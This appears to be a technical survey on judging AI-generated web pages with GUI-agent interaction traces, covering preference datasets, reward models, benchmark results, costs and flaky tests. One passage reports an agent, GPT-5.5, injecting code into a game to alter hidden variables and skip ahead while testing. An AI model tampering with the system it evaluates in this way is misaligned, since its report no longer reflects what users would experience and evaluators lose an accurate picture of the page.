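| More than 5% of characters differ | Near copies, including any where one broken line decides the vote |
| At least 60 seconds before the vote | Careless votes, but also quick and obvious decisions |
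| At most 10 minutes before the vote | Abandoned tabs, but also very thorough testing |
| No votes from 32 European countries or unknown locations | Most European users |

The time filters probably have the largest effect on what the votes mean. If a page builds but opens blank, a user may vote against it within ten seconds, and the dataset would leave out that vote. On *BigCodeArena*, most sessions were shorter than the one-minute minimum, although its timer may cover only one of the two applications.

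The average time from the end of coding to the vote was 230 seconds, which covers both sites and includes reading, waiting and time away from the screen. An even split would give just under two minutes per site, but a voter could have spent nearly all of the time on one.

The requests are more detailed than those in WebDev Arena, so voters have more to check. Their median length is 68 words, compared with 11 tokens (words or parts of words) in WebDev Arena. Games and brand sites are the largest of the seven categories, with 1,288 and 1,246 pairs.

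The filters suit a study of whether interaction helps a judge, but results on the dataset may not apply to snap decisions. The public release is also slightly different because it omits 468 pairs under Arena's internal policies, including 13% of the brand sites but only 2% of the games.

### Privacy and consent

A recorded session can reveal more about a user than a vote does. *BigCodeArena* logs the individual characters users type, so if someone enters a real name and phone number into a generated booking form, the log can contain both. For most preference research, it would be enough to record that the user filled in the field and when. Zhuo and colleagues try to remove personal details before releasing data but can't guarantee that they find everything. They also send users' requests to the companies that run the models.

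Arena's public statements about privacy have become more cautious. LMArena used to tell users that all prompts and votes were anonymous and not linked to personal information. Arena now advises users to leave sensitive information out of their conversations, some of which it makes public. Under Arena's *Privacy Policy*, outside AI providers may access personal information that users share. LMArena's *Cookie Policy* lets users opt out of some tracking, but that is a poor substitute for asking them whether they agree to have their clicks and typing recorded for training.

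The researchers asked for consent more directly. Chang and colleagues obtained ethics approval and consent, and stored gaze positions but no video. They warn that their results could encourage companies to track people without permission. OpenHands users opted in to the collection of statistical data, and Chen and colleagues are releasing only anonymised features because the sessions contain private code.

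Data protection law is probably why ArenaWebdevPreferences excludes the 27 members of the European Union, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, or a similar national law, applies in all of these countries. The United States has no federal equivalent, only what *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) calls a patchwork of state laws.

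The exclusion also means that a reward model trained only on such data would learn from no votes by people in Germany or France, and probably from few requests in German. Peng and colleagues cite earlier work showing that design preferences vary with cultural background, so developers who want to use the model for European products would need to collect votes there with consent and check whether its predictions still hold.

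## Predicting human preferences from interaction traces

A trace shows how a page behaved, but a vote depends on how people weigh that behaviour against the page's other qualities. An evaluator can predict a vote from two traces by comparing how many test cases each page passes, by showing both traces to a language model and asking which page is better, or by training a reward model with the trace as part of its input.

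### Comparing passed test cases

Suppose an agent runs five test cases on the two booking pages.

| Test case | Page A | Page B |
|---|---|---|
| "Next" opens the second step | Pass | Pass |
| A past date produces an error | Pass | Fail |
| The date is still there after "Back" | Pass | Fail |
| "Confirm" produces a confirmation | Pass | Fail |
| The booking is still there after a reload | Pass | Fail |

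Page A leads the count by five to one, and most voters would probably prefer it too. Page B has only three faults but fails four tests, because its "Confirm" button doesn't work and so there is no booking to keep after the reload.

The method becomes unreliable when both pages have faults. Suppose page C takes bookings but accepts past dates and loses the entry when the user presses "Back", while page D's only fault is a "Confirm" button that doesn't work. Each passes three tests, so the count predicts a tie. Without the reload test, page D wins by three to two, although nobody can book an appointment on it. With an extra test that the clinic receives the booking, page C wins by four to three. The winner depends on how many tests happen to involve the "Confirm" button.

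Weighting the tests helps only if the weights match what people care about. When Li and colleagues score a page, they give static quality half the total weight, behaviour a third, and the purpose of the request a sixth. Their average rubric has 15.6 static tests and 10.6 behaviour tests, so each test of either kind is worth about 3% of the total. A "Confirm" button that does nothing would lower the score about as much as a missing caption, unless the broken button made other tests fail too.

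A pass count also doesn't measure what the tests leave out, usually including most of a page's visual appeal. Two pages that pass every test tie even if nearly everyone prefers one of them. Such ties will become more common as coding models improve, since Claude Fable 5 already averages about 90% on the tests in *EvoWeb*.

Accurate verdicts on single tests aren't enough to predict human preferences. *JoyFrontBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write front-end code, compared an automated judge with human evaluators on 726 pass-or-fail criteria and found that they agreed on 83.5%. The paper treats agreement about whole applications as a separate measurement. The judge also matched the humans on 13 of 15 direct comparisons, but that sample is too small to support a firm conclusion.

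### Giving the traces to a judge or a reward model

A language-model judge can weigh the faults itself. Chi and colleagues give it the user's request and, for each site, the source code, a full-page screenshot and the trace. The trace consists of a video, or separate images if the model doesn't accept video, and a text record of the agent's actions and reasons. The judge then picks the better site. For example, it could prefer page C to page D because the trace shows that page D never completes a booking.

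The third method replaces the judge's general knowledge with training on votes. Chi and colleagues start from Qwen3.5-9B and add an output that produces a single number. The Bradley-Terry loss for their reward model is

L(θ) = − average over pairs of log σ( r(x, y_w, τ_w) − r(x, y_l, τ_l) )

Here x is the request, y is a site's code, τ is its trace, and r is the score from a model with parameters θ. The subscripts w and l mark the sites that won and lost the vote, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). This loss is the single-pair penalty described earlier, averaged over the training data, with the trace added to the model's input. The model can also score from the trace alone, by leaving out y, or from the code alone, by leaving out τ.

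The more wrong the model is about a pair, the more that pair affects training. If d is the winner's score minus the loser's, the size of the correction is proportional to 1 − σ(d). That factor is about 0.05 for a pair the model gets right by a margin of 3, and about 0.95 for a pair it gets wrong by the same margin. The pairs it gets wrong include real mistakes by the model but also careless votes for the worse site, so noisy labels can have a large effect.

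The reward model scores each site separately, while the language-model judge evaluates both together. Separate scoring lowered agreement for the untrained judges in *WebDevJudge*. Training on pairs should reduce this problem because it adjusts the scores until their differences fit people's choices.

### Static judges and an agent in WebDevJudge

Li and colleagues tested 17 language models, most of them from 2025, and one agent on their 654 pairs. The best static judge, GPT-4.1, matched the human label on 70.3% of pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4 matched it on 70.2%. Human evaluators matched it on 84.6%, and the agent on 60.6%. These rates include ties. Always choosing the second page would match the label on 42.2% of pairs.

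Li and colleagues also compared kinds of evidence, using five of the models that can read images.

| Evidence, with both pages judged together | Range across five models |
|---|---|
| Screenshots only | 59.5% to 62.1% |
| Code only | 64.5% to 69.6% |
| Code and screenshots | 65.8% to 70.3% |

Code was much more useful than an opening screenshot. Adding the screenshots to the code raised agreement by 0.3 to 2.6 percentage points, while removing the code lowered it by 3.7 to 10.7 points.

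A more specialised model doesn't seem to get much more out of the screenshots. In *PerceptUI*, Bougie, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to explain and predict people's answers to questions about interfaces. On *WebDevJudge*, it did modestly better than the other judges that saw only images, but agreement remained low for all of them. They suggest that some preferences depend on the interaction flow or on details that a static screenshot can't fully reveal. They also improved the model's instructions by having it learn from its errors. This helped less on *WebDevJudge* than on the three other benchmarks they tracked, which fits their explanation because better instructions can't supply information missing from the screenshots.

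Part of the gap between the agent's 60.6% and GPT-4.1's 70.3% comes from the scoring method, so not all of it is evidence against interactive judging. The agent scored one page at a time against a rubric, and Li and colleagues then compared the two totals, whereas GPT-4.1 judged both pages together.

| Judge | Method | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Both pages together, five-point ratings | 70.3% |
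| GPT-4.1 | One page at a time, five-point ratings | 60.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | One page at a time, rubric | 65.0% |
| Agent | One page at a time, rubric | 60.6% |

In the last two rows, which are the fairest comparison, the agent is 4.4 points behind instead of almost 10. With 654 pairs, each rate has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so the size of the remaining gap is uncertain. Still, the agent did no better than a model that never used the working pages, even though the agent had access to them.

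The rubric's behaviour tests gave the agent its best results, matching the human label on 55.7% of pairs when used alone, compared with 51.1% for the static tests and 39.5% for the tests of the request's purpose. The purpose tests may have matched least often partly because an average rubric has fewer than four of them, so two pages can easily tie, whereas only about a sixth of the human labels are ties.

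### Planning and execution errors

The agent has three stages. A planner lists what to check, an executor operates the page, and a summariser combines the results. Li and colleagues attribute the poor result to errors that build up across these stages.

Planning fails because most requests are vague. A plan for "make me a booking page" can be so general that almost any page passes, so it can't distinguish between two pages. It can also be so specific that a good page fails over a small difference, such as using a calendar where the plan expects a list of dates. The agent here used rubrics written by a language model as its plan, so it had the same faults.

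The executor was UI-TARS-1.5, a GUI agent from ByteDance. It could take at most 5 steps for a simple interaction and 15 for a complex one before it had to give a conclusion. In one task, the agent didn't find a "regenerate" control that was visible in the screenshot, and it concluded that the task was impossible.

To measure such errors, Li and colleagues had a language model write 502 short tasks for generated pages, then checked by hand which ones a user could carry out. They found that 279 were possible and 223 were not, usually because a control was missing or did nothing. The precision and recall they report imply the following counts.

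| Judge | Possible tasks it passed, out of 279 | Impossible tasks it passed, out of 223 |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5, operating the page | 196 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1, reading the code | 251 | 97 |

Both were right on 75.1% of tasks but made different mistakes. GPT-4.1 often found code that looked relevant and assumed it worked, so it would be more likely to pass page B's "Confirm" button if the button had some faulty code behind it. The agent passed far fewer broken features, but it failed 83 that worked. In a comparison of two pages, these false failures count against whichever page is harder for the agent to operate.

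### Failing to recognise equivalent features

Some mistakes don't involve operating the page. One rubric required a row of stars for grading "Demonstration", and the page had a similar row labelled "Presentation". Under the instructions, an equivalent feature counted even if its wording differed, so the human evaluators accepted the row. A language model and the agent both marked the requirement as unmet.

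Such errors aren't universal. In a related example, GPT-4.1 accepted "Organization" as one of the general grading categories a rubric called for, while DeepSeek-R1 and UI-TARS-1.5 did not. But the problem is serious for open-ended requests because the planner has to predict what a page will contain before seeing it. As with a fixed script, a good page can lose just because its wording differs from what was expected.

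Judging the pages together may reduce this disadvantage, since the judge can see that "Presentation" on one page serves the same purpose as "Demonstration" on the other. Written criteria also matter less in direct comparisons, where models agreed with the human labels about as often without any criteria as with a rating scale or a rubric.

### Combining the agent with a static judge

Li and colleagues then combined the two kinds of judge. A language model judged the tests of purpose and static quality, and a behaviour test counted as passed if either the language model or the agent passed it. Agreement rose from 65.0% to 66.2% with GPT-4.1 and from 66.3% to 67.6% with DeepSeek-V3, a gain of eight or nine pairs in each case.

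This rule lets the agent correct the code reader in only one direction. A successful run by the agent can restore a pass when the code reader wrongly fails a feature, but a failed run has no effect when the code reader wrongly passes one, such as a dead "Confirm" button. The rule makes sense for an agent that fails so many working features. A more reliable agent could be allowed to overrule the code reader in both directions, or the judge could interpret the agent's evidence.

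### Adding a trace to the code

Chi and colleagues take the last of these approaches. They tested it on their 6,858 pairs, which have no ties, with GPT 5.6 Luna operating the sites. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, agreement with the votes rose as they added evidence:

| Evidence given to Gemini 3 Flash | Agreement rate |
|---|---|
| Code | 65.6% |
| Code and a screenshot | 67.6% |
| Code, a screenshot and an iterative trace | 69.1% |

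The full gain is 3.5 percentage points, or about 240 more correct pairs. More than half of it comes from the screenshot, and the other 1.5 points, about 100 pairs, come from the trace. The trace's share is the better measure of what interaction adds.

When GPT 5.6 Luna was the judge, its results didn't differ significantly between any of the conditions. Chi and colleagues speculate that it is optimised for code and uses visual information poorly, since its results got worse after they added even one screenshot. Luna had also operated the sites, so a model that performs well as an agent may still learn little from the resulting trace. An evaluator should test each judge with and without traces before paying for them.

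The trained reward model did slightly better than either language-model judge. The paper reports its best agreement with human preferences when given traces as 70.2% in one place and 70.8% in another. This is probably because Chi and colleagues trained models with two versions of the code, one with only the main application file and one with the full source up to a limit. They state that the model given the full source and no trace reached 69.7%, so the 68.2% they pair with 70.2% must come from the main-file version. If so, traces raised agreement from 68.2% to 70.2% with the main file and from 69.7% to 70.8% with the full source.

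The gain with the full source may be smaller partly because the model accepts only 32,768 tokens per site. Only 10% of full-source inputs reached that limit without visual evidence, but 60% did with an iterative trace. The software keeps the images whole, so it may cut some of the code to fit a long trace. With only the main file, about 2% of inputs reached the limit. A model with room for all the code and the whole trace might gain more than 1.1 points.

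A model trained on iterative traces without code reached 69.0% agreement with human preferences, only 0.7 points below the model with the full source and no trace. These traces can therefore largely replace code in a reward model, which is useful when developers can open an application but can't see its source. Agreement fell further without the code when the traces came from one-shot planning or random clicking.

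Arena reports that its reward model for text predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than leading language-model judges. Chi and colleagues' model beats Gemini 3 Flash by only 1.7 points. Arena draws on millions of comparisons for its reward models, while Chi and colleagues used 20,160. Their test pairs were also newer than the training pairs, so the model had to judge more advanced sites than it had learned from, which makes the test harder but more realistic.

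### Where traces help most

Results varied widely around the average by type of site. Chi and colleagues compared iterative traces with code and a screenshot in seven categories, using both language-model judges and the reward model with each version of the code. Traces were significantly better in 14 of the 28 comparisons and significantly worse in one, with no significant difference in the other 13. Chance alone would typically produce one or two significant results in that many comparisons, so it could easily account for the single loss but not for all 14 gains.

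Simulations benefited most, with an average gain of 2.8 points, followed by games with 1.7. The gain for simulations was significant in all four set-ups, including the one with GPT 5.6 Luna as judge. Traces can therefore improve Luna's predictions in some cases, even though its overall result didn't change.

This pattern makes sense because motion and rules are central to simulations and games, while a brand site's opening page shows much of what a voter will judge. An evaluator with a limited budget could collect traces for games and simulations first and use screenshots for simpler sites.

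### How much of a game the reward model needs to see

A further set of experiments used 3,327 pairs of games, all played by GPT 5.4 Mini. Chi and colleagues trained most of the reward models ten times from different random starts. The table gives average agreement for three model sizes, in billions of parameters.

| Reward model | Code | Code and screenshot | Code and trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 68.8% | 68.8% | 70.2% |
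| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.6% | 69.3% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 69.8% | 70.7% | 71.4% |

Adding the interaction trace improved results at every model size, by 1.4 to 1.6 points over code alone. For the 9B model, this gain was slightly larger than the 1.2 points gained by tripling the model's size and still using only code. The trace's gain over code plus a screenshot was smaller for larger models, falling from about 1.5 points at 4B to 0.8 at 27B.

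Nearly all of the benefit came from the images. Adding only the agent's actions and reasons to the code left agreement at 68.7%. With the video, agreement was 70.2% whether or not the text was included. The agent's account of what it was doing seems of little use to a trained model that is given images of the result.

Chi and colleagues also removed the code and varied how much of the recording the 9B model received:

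| Images from the start of the recording | Agreement rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64.4% |
| 4 | 67.8% |
| 26 | 69.3% |

Going from one image to four produced about 70% of the improvement gained by going from one to 26. The first image of a game may show only a title screen, while the next few can show how the character moves and whether the controls respond. Later images add less, either because the agent makes little progress or because voters' preferences depend heavily on their first impression of play. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

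Agreement with human preferences stayed between 64.9% and 65.3% for a single screenshot at every resolution tested, while a low-resolution recording with all 26 images reached 68.3%. An evaluator with limited space should therefore reduce image quality before reducing the number of images. The recordings also included the agent's text, which the screenshots lacked. That text made no difference when the model had the code, but Chi and colleagues didn't test its effect separately without the code.

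### The policy that collects the traces

A reward model trained on one kind of trace may have to score another. Chi and colleagues trained models without code on traces from each of three interaction policies and tested each model on all three kinds of trace. The figures are agreement rates on the full preference dataset.

| Traces used in training | Scored from random clicking | Scored from one-shot plans | Scored from iterative traces |
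|---|---|---|---|
| Random clicking | 67.95% | 68.05% | 68.85% |
| One-shot plans | 67.72% | 69.03% | 68.67% |
| Iterative | 67.29% | 68.39% | 70.07% |

The best result used iterative traces for both training and scoring. A model trained on random-clicking traces improved by 0.9 points when it scored iterative traces instead, while a model trained on iterative traces lost 2.8 points when it scored random-clicking traces. If a developer can collect iterative traces for only one stage, scoring is the better choice.

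Each row comes from one selected model, whereas the main results average five models. That may be why the last figure is a point higher than the 69.0% reported for iterative traces without code. Differences of a few tenths of a point, such as the one-shot model's drop on iterative traces, could easily disappear if the experiment were repeated.

For games, the effect of the policy was much larger. Random key presses seldom get far in a game, and replacing random actions with iterative play at the scoring stage raised agreement by 2.4 to 5.1 points, depending on the model. For sites built from a user's reference design, iterative traces lowered agreement by 1.7 points when the model had learned from random clicking, so better interaction doesn't help with every kind of site.

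Another test replaced the GPT 5.4 Mini recordings with recordings by Qwen3.5-27B, a weaker agent. Reward models trained on the original recordings lost 2.7 to 3.1 points on almost the same set of games. The loss was about twice their gain from traces, so they scored below the models that had only the code.

Chi and colleagues attribute the loss to lower-quality interaction. Some of it may come from unfamiliarity, because the reward models had learned from only one of the two agents, which probably play differently. Training another reward model on the Qwen recordings would separate the two causes. Until then, a developer who changes the agent should assume that the reward model needs retraining, or at least retesting.

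### Why the two studies point in different directions

In *WebDevJudge*, the agent did worse than static judges, while in the later study, interaction improved a static judge. The main reason is probably that the two studies used the agent differently. Li and colleagues replaced the static evidence with the agent's verdicts, so if the agent missed the "Confirm" button, the summariser received only a failed test and could not detect the mistake. Chi and colleagues kept the code and the screenshot and added the trace, so their judge could see that a click had landed in the wrong place, check the code for the button, and discount the failure.

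The two studies' results are closer where their methods are similar. Adding the agent's verdicts to a static judge in *WebDevJudge* raised agreement by 1.2 or 1.3 points, and adding a trace to code and a screenshot gave Gemini 3 Flash a gain of 1.5 points. *WebVR* (2026), a benchmark for recreating web pages from videos, also supports combining types of evidence. Experts chose which of two generated pages better matched a reference video in appearance and motion. An automated judge agreed with them 76.7% of the time on average when given only code, and 79.3% when given only video of the generated pages. Every judge model tested did best with both. Resemblance to a video is a narrower question than preference, so these rates should not be compared with the other two studies' figures.

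Several other differences make it impossible to attribute the whole change to one cause. UI-TARS-1.5 dates from 2025 and GPT 5.6 Luna from 2026, and the quality of the agent clearly matters. The earlier agent worked through a list of tests, while the later one explored as a user might. One dataset uses expert labels based on rubrics, and the other uses users' votes. A direct test would run both methods with the same agent on the same pairs.

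### The size of the gain against the noise in the votes

Noisy votes make a real improvement look smaller. Suppose that most people would prefer one page in each pair, and that a recorded vote matches this majority view with probability q. If a judge picks the majority's page with probability p, and its errors are unrelated to the odd votes, then

observed agreement = p·q + (1 − p)·(1 − q)

The judge matches the vote when both follow the majority or both depart from it. If p is the rate at which the judge picks the majority's page and q is the rate at which a vote does, a gain in p changes the observed agreement rate by that gain multiplied by 2q − 1. No one has measured q for the dataset from Chi and colleagues. In the older data behind *WebDevJudge*, experts matched the public vote on 77.4% of decided pairs. If q were also 77.4%, the multiplier would be 0.55, so an observed gain of 1.5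 points would correspond to a gain of about 2.7 points in p, and 3.5 points to about 6.4.

If q were 0.85, the same gains would correspond to 2.1 and 5.0 points. The true values could lie outside these ranges, because judges probably make most of their mistakes on the pairs that also divide people. Random noise in the votes can't explain the gains, since all the conditions used the same votes and chance errors would affect them about equally.

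Human evaluators on *WebDevJudge* agreed 84.6% of the time with labels that experts assigned using rubrics, a figure that includes ties. The newer dataset's labels are single votes by users with no shared standard, so 84.6% isn't a ceiling for it. Measuring human performance on the newer labels would require a second group of people to use the same pairs of sites and vote again.

Even that would not give a strict upper limit. If q is 0.774 for every pair, two randomly chosen people agree only 65% of the time, because either may disagree with the majority. A model that always picked the majority's page would match 77.4% of votes. A reward model can therefore agree with users more often than they agree with one another. Arena argues that reward models also need to represent ties explicitly. The models from Chi and colleagues learned only from decided votes, so their agreement rates don't measure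 whether they can recognise a pair that users would call equal.

A gain of 1.5 points means 15 more correct choices in every 1,000 pairs. This matters less for ranking coding models, where errors on single pairs tend to average out. Arena already uses reward models in place of voters to rank newly released models, and in its test these rankings correlated above 0.98 with those from live votes. The gain matters more when developers use the score to choose between two particular pages or to train a generator, because each wrong choice has a direct effect.

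## What interactive evaluation costs

Traces raise agreement by only a point or two, so their cost matters. Chi and colleagues call cost one of the biggest bottlenecks in using GUI agents, and it mostly limited them to GPT 5.6 Luna as their agent.

### The formula and a worked budget

For a set of paired interfaces, the cost is

cost = pairs × 2 candidates × runs × (setup + steps × cost per step + judging)

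Setup means building the app, hosting it and resetting its data. Each step requires a model call to choose the action, images and text for the model to read, and time for the page to respond. The judging cost per session is the cost of scoring that session, or half the cost of comparing two. Human checks are an additional cost, usually for a sample of pairs.

For example, evaluating 1,000 pairs with one 30-step run per candidate requires 2,000 sessions. A language-model judge that compares each pair twice, swapping the sides the second time, adds 2,000 calls under every policy.

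| Interaction policy | Calls to choose actions | Calls to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative | 60,000 | 2,000 |
| One-shot | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Heuristic | 0 | 2,000 |

The judging calls are large because each contains two traces. With 30 images per trace and an assumed 1,000 tokens per image, the images alone come to 120 million tokens. At $2 per million tokens, they would cost $240, even if a random policy operated the interface. Running every session three times would triple all these totals.

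*Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*, published in November 2026, reports the cost of each part of a session. In its WebCatalyst training system, an agent takes up to eight actions on a generated page. One judge assesses each action, and another scores the whole session. The agent and both judges use GPT-5.6 Terra, priced at $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. The last column scales the measured costs to the example.

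| Part of the session | Measured cost, up to 8 steps | Estimate for 2,000 sessions of 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing actions | $0.145 | $1,090 |
| Judging each step | $0.155 | $1,160 |
| Judging the whole session | $0.036 | $70 |
| Total | $0.336 | $2,320 |

The estimate assumes that every step costs the same, so it is probably a little low for long sessions, where the history grows. An evaluator who needs only one verdict per session could halve the cost by dropping the step judge.

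Input accounts for 83% of the agent's cost. The agent reads about 60,000 tokens per session and writes about 2,000. At each step, it receives a screenshot, up to 12,000 characters of source code, a list of up to 40 controls and the history so far.

### Images carried in context

An agent that keeps its old screenshots pays to read them again at every step. If a session has T steps and each image takes v tokens, the images cost

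- v × T × (T + 1) / 2 tokens if the agent keeps them all
- v × T tokens if it keeps only the latest

If all earlier screenshots are resent at each step, a 30-step session requires sending 465 images instead of 30. At 1,000 tokens per image and $2 per million tokens, the images for 2,000 sessions would cost $1,860 instead of $120.

Caching narrows the gap, because providers usually charge less for input they have recently processed. In *VISTA* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build apps from visual designs, cached input made up 87% to 99% of all tokens in every case but one. Evaluating an app is a different task, but a long testing session also resends much of the same material, so a token count is a poor guide to price unless it includes the cached share.

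Dropping old screenshots can hide faults such as page B's lost date, unless the agent wrote the date down earlier. *Computer-Use Agents as Judges for Generative User Interface* (2025) instead condenses a session into a single image of its key regions, which cuts visual tokens by 76.2% on average. The judge can then miss a fault if the image leaves out the region where it appeared.

### Measured times and prices

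The table gives averages per app from two studies.

| Study | Method | Time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealDevWorld, August 2025 | AppEvalPilot | 9.0 min | $0.26 |
| RealDevWorld, August 2025 | Browser-Use | 13.5 min | $1.13 |
| RealDevWorld, August 2025 | WebVoyager with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.6 min | $0.10 |
| CATJudge, 2026 | Browser code | 9.1 min | $1.77 |
| CATJudge, 2026 | Mouse and keyboard | 13.9 min | $3.05 |

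At the rates Bian and colleagues measured in RealDevWorld, testing 2,000 apps with AppEvalPilot would take 300 machine-hours (15 hours on twenty machines) and cost $520. Browser-Use would take 450 machine-hours and cost $2,260. WebVoyager would take only 53 machine-hours and cost $200, but its scores followed the human testers' much less closely than AppEvalPilot's did.

The CATJudge figures come from *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which Claude Opus 4.7 searched 102 generated apps for bugs. It had up to 250 turns per app, so the sessions could be much longer than the 30 steps in the example. The model wrote Playwright code to control the browser in one set-up, and code to move the mouse and press keys in the other.

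Browser code needed 3,912 model calls and 0.89 billion tokens for the whole set, and cost $181. Mouse and keyboard control needed 5,982 calls and 1.96 billion tokens, and cost $311. Hong, Zhang and colleagues explain that one browser script can carry out several actions and return a combined result, whereas mouse control takes more calls, each with another screenshot. Browser code also scored higher at finding known bugs, with 42.6 out of 100 against 32.9.

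Controlling a game through code can save time, but it can also make the session less useful for predicting votes. In one session, GPT-5.5 tested a space shooter whose boss appears after about two minutes. It added code to the page that let it read and change the game's hidden variables, then skipped ahead. This is an efficient way to find bugs, but many voters would never reach the boss, and the trace is poor evidence of how the game feels to play.

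### Waiting time

Slow checks can delay training even when they are cheap. In October 2026, Xiao and colleagues measured a training run in which GPT-5.6 Luna operated each generated page through Browser-Use. Checking took 214 seconds per sample, or about 13 seconds for each of the 16 steps in an average task. It took up 39.9% of the training time, more than any other part.

In a separate comparison, they replaced model-based checks with executable tests made from recorded sessions:

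| Training method | Checking, seconds per sample | Whole training cycle, seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|
| WebGen-Agent, with a GUI agent | 130.0 | 392.0 |
| WebGen-R1, with a model judging the page | 92.4 | 367.3 |
| *InterWebCoder*, with executable tests | 2.1 | 281.2 |

The tests cut checking time by more than 97% but made training only 1.3 to 1.4 times faster overall, because writing the candidate pages and updating the model still took about 279 seconds per sample. Even an instant check could not have made the WebGen-Agent run more than 1.5 times faster.

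The tests also cost money to make. In the trial on 249 tasks, the best version of the pipeline used about 6 cents' worth of tokens per task. Developers pay that once and can then run the test on every candidate page, while a GUI agent costs money for each page it evaluates.

Rate limits on model calls can cause longer waits than the browser does. WebCatalyst checks 80 pages at each training step, with up to 17 calls per page, and its provider allowed 50 calls a minute. At that rate, the calls alone could take 27 minutes, and the measured time was about 40. The 60,000 calls in the worked example would take 20 hours at the same limit.

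Over 40 training steps, the checks cost about $1,075 and took roughly 27 hours. Generation and training used 26.7 GPU-hours, or just over three hours on the eight GPUs, so the GPUs must have been idle for most of the run. Another version ran an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, as agent and judge on four of the GPUs, and finished in about 24 hours, using 192 GPU-hours. A developer renting all eight GPUs throughout would need about 240 GPU-hours for the version that paid for outside calls, so the open model could be cheaper as well as faster.

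Iterative agents are hard to afford in larger training runs. Chi and colleagues trained a page-writing model for 35 updates of 3,072 attempts each, about 107,500 in total. Running an iterative agent for 30 steps on every site would have required up to 3.2 million calls. At WebCatalyst's average of 1.8 cents per action, those calls would cost about $59,000, not including judging. Chi and colleagues used random clicking instead to save money and time.

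### Human checks

Human evaluation can cost less than automated evaluation. Voters in Chi and colleagues' dataset took an average of 230 seconds per pair, so one vote on each of 1,000 pairs would take 64 hours. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, that is about $1.92 per pair. Two AppEvalPilot sessions cost $0.52 at 2025 prices, but two Browser-Use sessions cost $2.26.

The figure for human evaluation excludes recruitment and quality control, and annotators would need longer if they had to follow a rubric or explain their votes. Still, checking a random 100 pairs would take about six and a half hours of voting, which would cost little compared with training on a faulty judge.

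### Spending less on each session

The simplest way to reduce the number of calls is to let the agent finish early. If the average session ends after 12 steps rather than 30, the example needs 24,000 calls instead of 60,000. For games, a reward model gets most of the benefit of a full recording from the first few images.

Early stopping can favour pages whose faults appear late, such as a booking that disappears after a reload. An agent may also stop sooner on a page that is hard to operate, and the judge may then wrongly infer from the short trace that the page has few features. Setting the same minimum number of steps for both candidates would reduce this problem.

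Planning all the actions in one pass costs less than running a full agent loop, which *The Verification Horizon* calls impractical for judging because of its cost and because errors build up from one decision to the next. The paper's planner receives the page's accessibility tree, the browser's state and the keys that the page responds to, then writes the full list of actions before Playwright carries them out. A planned click can miss its target on a screen the planner never saw, so this method probably puts pages with unusual later steps at a disadvantage.

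An evaluator can also reserve extra effort for failed tests, to find working features that the agent wrongly failed. *DiagEval* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the point where a failed session probably went wrong, and the agent then tries another route, looks for hidden content or repeats the action. With Gemini 3 Flash as the agent, this was more accurate than AppEvalPilot with the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 and cost less than half as much per test case. But the method doesn't recheck passes, so it can't catch a broken feature that the agent passed.

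### Staged evaluation

Staged evaluation uses evidence that takes little compute to gather on every pair and sends only some pairs to an agent. The first stage can be a few automatic checks, such as whether each page loads. These checks are good at rejecting broken pages but rarely show which of two pages that run is better. In *DashArena* (2026), a benchmark of interactive dashboards, checking only whether each dashboard rendered and whether a program could replay the interactions produced a tie on 89 of 99 pairs and matched the human label on 8.1% of pairs. Adding rules about successful steps and changed components raised agreement to 42.4%, while a trained judge with screenshots and interaction evidence reached 79.8%.

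A static judge can settle more pairs without an agent. Suppose a reward model that reads only code scores the pages in all 1,000 pairs, and the evaluator sends an agent only to pairs whose scores differ by less than about 0.62. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, each page in those pairs has between a 35% and a 65% chance of winning. If 300 pairs fall in that range, the agent needs 18,000 calls instead of 60,000. If the static judge is a language model, the evaluator could instead send the agent to pairs where the judge's verdict changes when the two pages are shown in the opposite order.

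A static judge's confident errors go unchecked. If page B looked much better than page A, the judge might strongly prefer it and never send the pair to an agent that would find B's broken "Confirm" button. Such errors would tend to favour attractive pages that don't work, and a reward model trained on the results would learn the same bias.

Auditing a random 10% of the 700 confident pairs would show roughly how many of their verdicts are wrong. It would add 4,200 calls, for a total of 22,200, still well under half the original number. If the audit overturned 7 of its 70 verdicts, the evaluator should expect about 70 wrong verdicts among the 700, with a plausible range of roughly 35 to 135. The evaluator could then widen the range of pairs that go to the agent. In an estimate of a judge's overall agreement rate, each audited pair should count ten times because it represents ten confident pairs.

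An initial static score can also influence the score given after interaction. In *Cookie-Bench*, Yang and colleagues give every page a provisional static score, then operate the page and revise the score only after the session ends. They wait because a judgement made partway through would anchor how the judge interprets the rest. The provisional score could have the same effect, so it may be safer to have a second judge score the session without seeing it, then combine the two scores.

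## Why repeated runs disagree

Repeated tests of an unchanged interface can give different results, which testers call flakiness. For example, an agent may book an appointment on a page, report that booking works, and then fail the same test an hour later.

Average scores tend to hide disagreement between runs. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on individual interface components, gave four models the same 278 tasks twice. When the models worked through Browser-Use, their average pass rates barely changed, but between 2.5% and 9% of individual results switched between pass and fail. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent using Anthropic's Sonnet model attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 24 of them at least once but only 12 every time. Such differences can affect a comparison of two pages, which depends on individual results.

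Repeated runs can disagree because of the interface, the agent, or the harness (the software that opens the page, carries out the agent's actions and takes the screenshots). Only a fault in the interface should count against the page.

### Interfaces that change between runs

Flaky interface tests are older than GUI agents. *An Empirical Analysis of UI-based Flaky Tests* (Romano, Song and colleagues, 2021) examined 235 flaky tests from web and Android projects. All were ordinary automated tests, so agents did not cause the failures.

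One test failed when a label had to load a user's picture from another server and that server was slow. A charting library moved the bars and the axes of a chart separately, and the bars' positions depended on which started moving first. A calendar test failed only on the first two days of a month. Random content can also make runs disagree, as when a card game deals an easy hand in one session and a hard one in the next.

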